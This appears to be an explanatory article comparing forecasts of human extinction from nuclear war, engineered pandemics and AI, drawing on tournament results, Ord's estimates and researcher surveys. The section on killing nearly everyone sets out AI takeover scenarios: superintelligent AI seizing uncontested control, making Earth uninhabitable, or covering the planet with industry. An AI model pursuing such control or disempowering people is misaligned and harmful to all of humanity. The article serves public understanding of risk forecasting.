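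The superforecasters' low figure for engineered disease is harder to reconcile with RAND's analysis, in which disease was a more plausible extinction threat than nuclear war. They thought nuclear weapons were 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, mostly because they thought a nuclear catastrophe was five times as likely to happen as one caused by engineered pathogens. They gave similar odds that either kind of catastrophe, once it had happened, would lead to extinction.

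### Ord's estimate and its critics

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 0.1 percent from nuclear war, 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics, and 10 percent from AI. By existential catastrophe he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse from which survivors never recover. His estimate for extinction alone from nuclear war would therefore be lower than 0.1 percent, and probably not far from the superforecasters' 0.074 percent.

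The researcher Carl Shulman thinks Ord's nuclear figure is too high, and has long argued that people shouldn't focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction. He worries more about what might follow a war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries. Governments might stop cooperating, someone might release biological weapons while defences against them were in disarray, and a dictatorship might gain permanent control with the help of AI. If Shulman is right, the weapons themselves are less likely to cause extinction than Ord estimated, but nuclear war is not much less dangerous to humanity's future.

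The tournament's figures are open to the same criticism. A reader who had read the participants' reasons commented on the Institute's announcement that they had considered the right things but still overestimated the risk. Jeffrey Ladish put the chance of extinction below 1 percent even if the major powers used their entire arsenals, whereas the superforecasters' answers imply nearly 2 percent after a catastrophe that might be much smaller.

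A careful estimate can only go so low, however. Suppose a calculation finds essentially no chance of extinction after a nuclear war, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it omits something important, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it does. The overall risk is then at least one in a million, however small the calculated figure. Shulman is probably right about the direction of Ord's error, but any estimate of its size depends on how much one trusts climate and crop models that nobody has tested on a real war.

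### The difficulty of killing nearly everyone

One team in the tournament wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". Several other teams made the same argument. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who don't rely on the rest of civilization. Another thought that a single isolated tribe could keep the species from going extinct even after the worst possible biological attack.

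Some participants added that an AI would have no reason to try to kill everyone. One team wrote that an AI wouldn't exterminate raccoons, because they are no threat to it, and that people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea are no threat either. Other participants replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or make the Earth uninhabitable for its own purposes, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

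The article *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, addresses the second reply. It accepts that even a global nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an AI might ignore remote communities. But it argues that a superintelligent AI in uncontested control could expand its industry until people had nowhere to live. The AI might capture all the sun's energy, cover the land with factories and power plants, or take the planet apart for materials.

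AISafety.info concedes the argument about weapons and relies on industrial growth instead, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the story of Sable. Its answer depends on three assumptions, which it states openly: that someone builds a superintelligence, that the superintelligence gains complete control, and that it cares nothing for people. The answer also sets no deadline, so a participant could accept all of it and still give a low probability of extinction by 2100 if they expected covering the planet with machines to take longer.

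The deadline affected the answers. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to the Institute's summary, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. One of the main remaining disagreements in the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI. The two groups were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes.

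### Newer estimates for AI

The tournament's AI forecasts are out of date. Participants stopped revising them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. It reached that standard in July 2025. But correcting for this might not raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction much. The same people who said 1 percent on the assumption of human-level AI by 2070 had said 0.225 percent without that assumption.

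AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the results. The group collected the answers in December 2024 from about 10 percent of the nearly 20,000 researchers it had invited. The respondents gave the worst outcomes of AI a median probability of 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and an average of 18.3 percent.

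The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The world at the end of Clymer's scenario, where people live on in glass domes, would presumably count. Someone who thought extinction had a 1 percent chance and lasting disempowerment 9 percent would answer 10 percent, and so would someone who thought extinction had a 9 percent chance and disempowerment 1 percent. The answers therefore don't show how likely the researchers thought extinction was, so comparing their 10 percent directly with the 3 percent that AI experts gave in the tournament would be a mistake.

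Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised the framing of the same question in the previous survey. In that survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that, depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question. Their agreement with the survey only weakly confirms its results, because the models have probably learned from text that discusses such surveys.

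The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI again in late spring 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the poll was about a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Even a high probability estimate wouldn't be a forecast of extinction.

In September 2026 Axios reported that several researchers at AI companies had publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent. That is more than 25 times the chance the superforecasters gave in 2022 for the whole period to 2100. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in an interview described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva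 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers admitted that their sample wasn't representative.

Other warnings from that month are easy to mistake for forecasts of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Axios noted that some people use "p(doom)", the popular name for such estimates, to mean only extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. Published figures run as high as 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate was 10 to 20 percent, said that anyone who gives a number is "really just making a wild guess".

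### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters usually learn how good they are by comparing many predictions with what happened. They can't do this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened, and survival would provide little evidence about who was right. In 2022, the experts gave humanity a 94 percent chance of surviving to 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

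The Institute has therefore looked for indirect signs of good judgment. One is reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers. Those who did best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they knew their colleagues well.

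Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the first 38 questions to be resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants held no consistent view about the risk of extinction.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested this. The choice of participants matters too. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting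 of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction by AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed. Some participants complained afterwards about hastily written notes, slow replies and teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and about half the experts dropped out.

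The gap between a person's forecasts for nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction is more informative than either figure alone, because someone who overestimates every danger will overestimate both. Every group the Institute asked rated extinction much less likely than catastrophe, including a sample of college graduates, who put extinction at 2 percent and catastrophe at 10 percent. But this agreement isn't independent evidence that people would survive. The participants had no more experience of nuclear winter than anyone else, and several teams relied on the same Rutgers-led food study of 2022.
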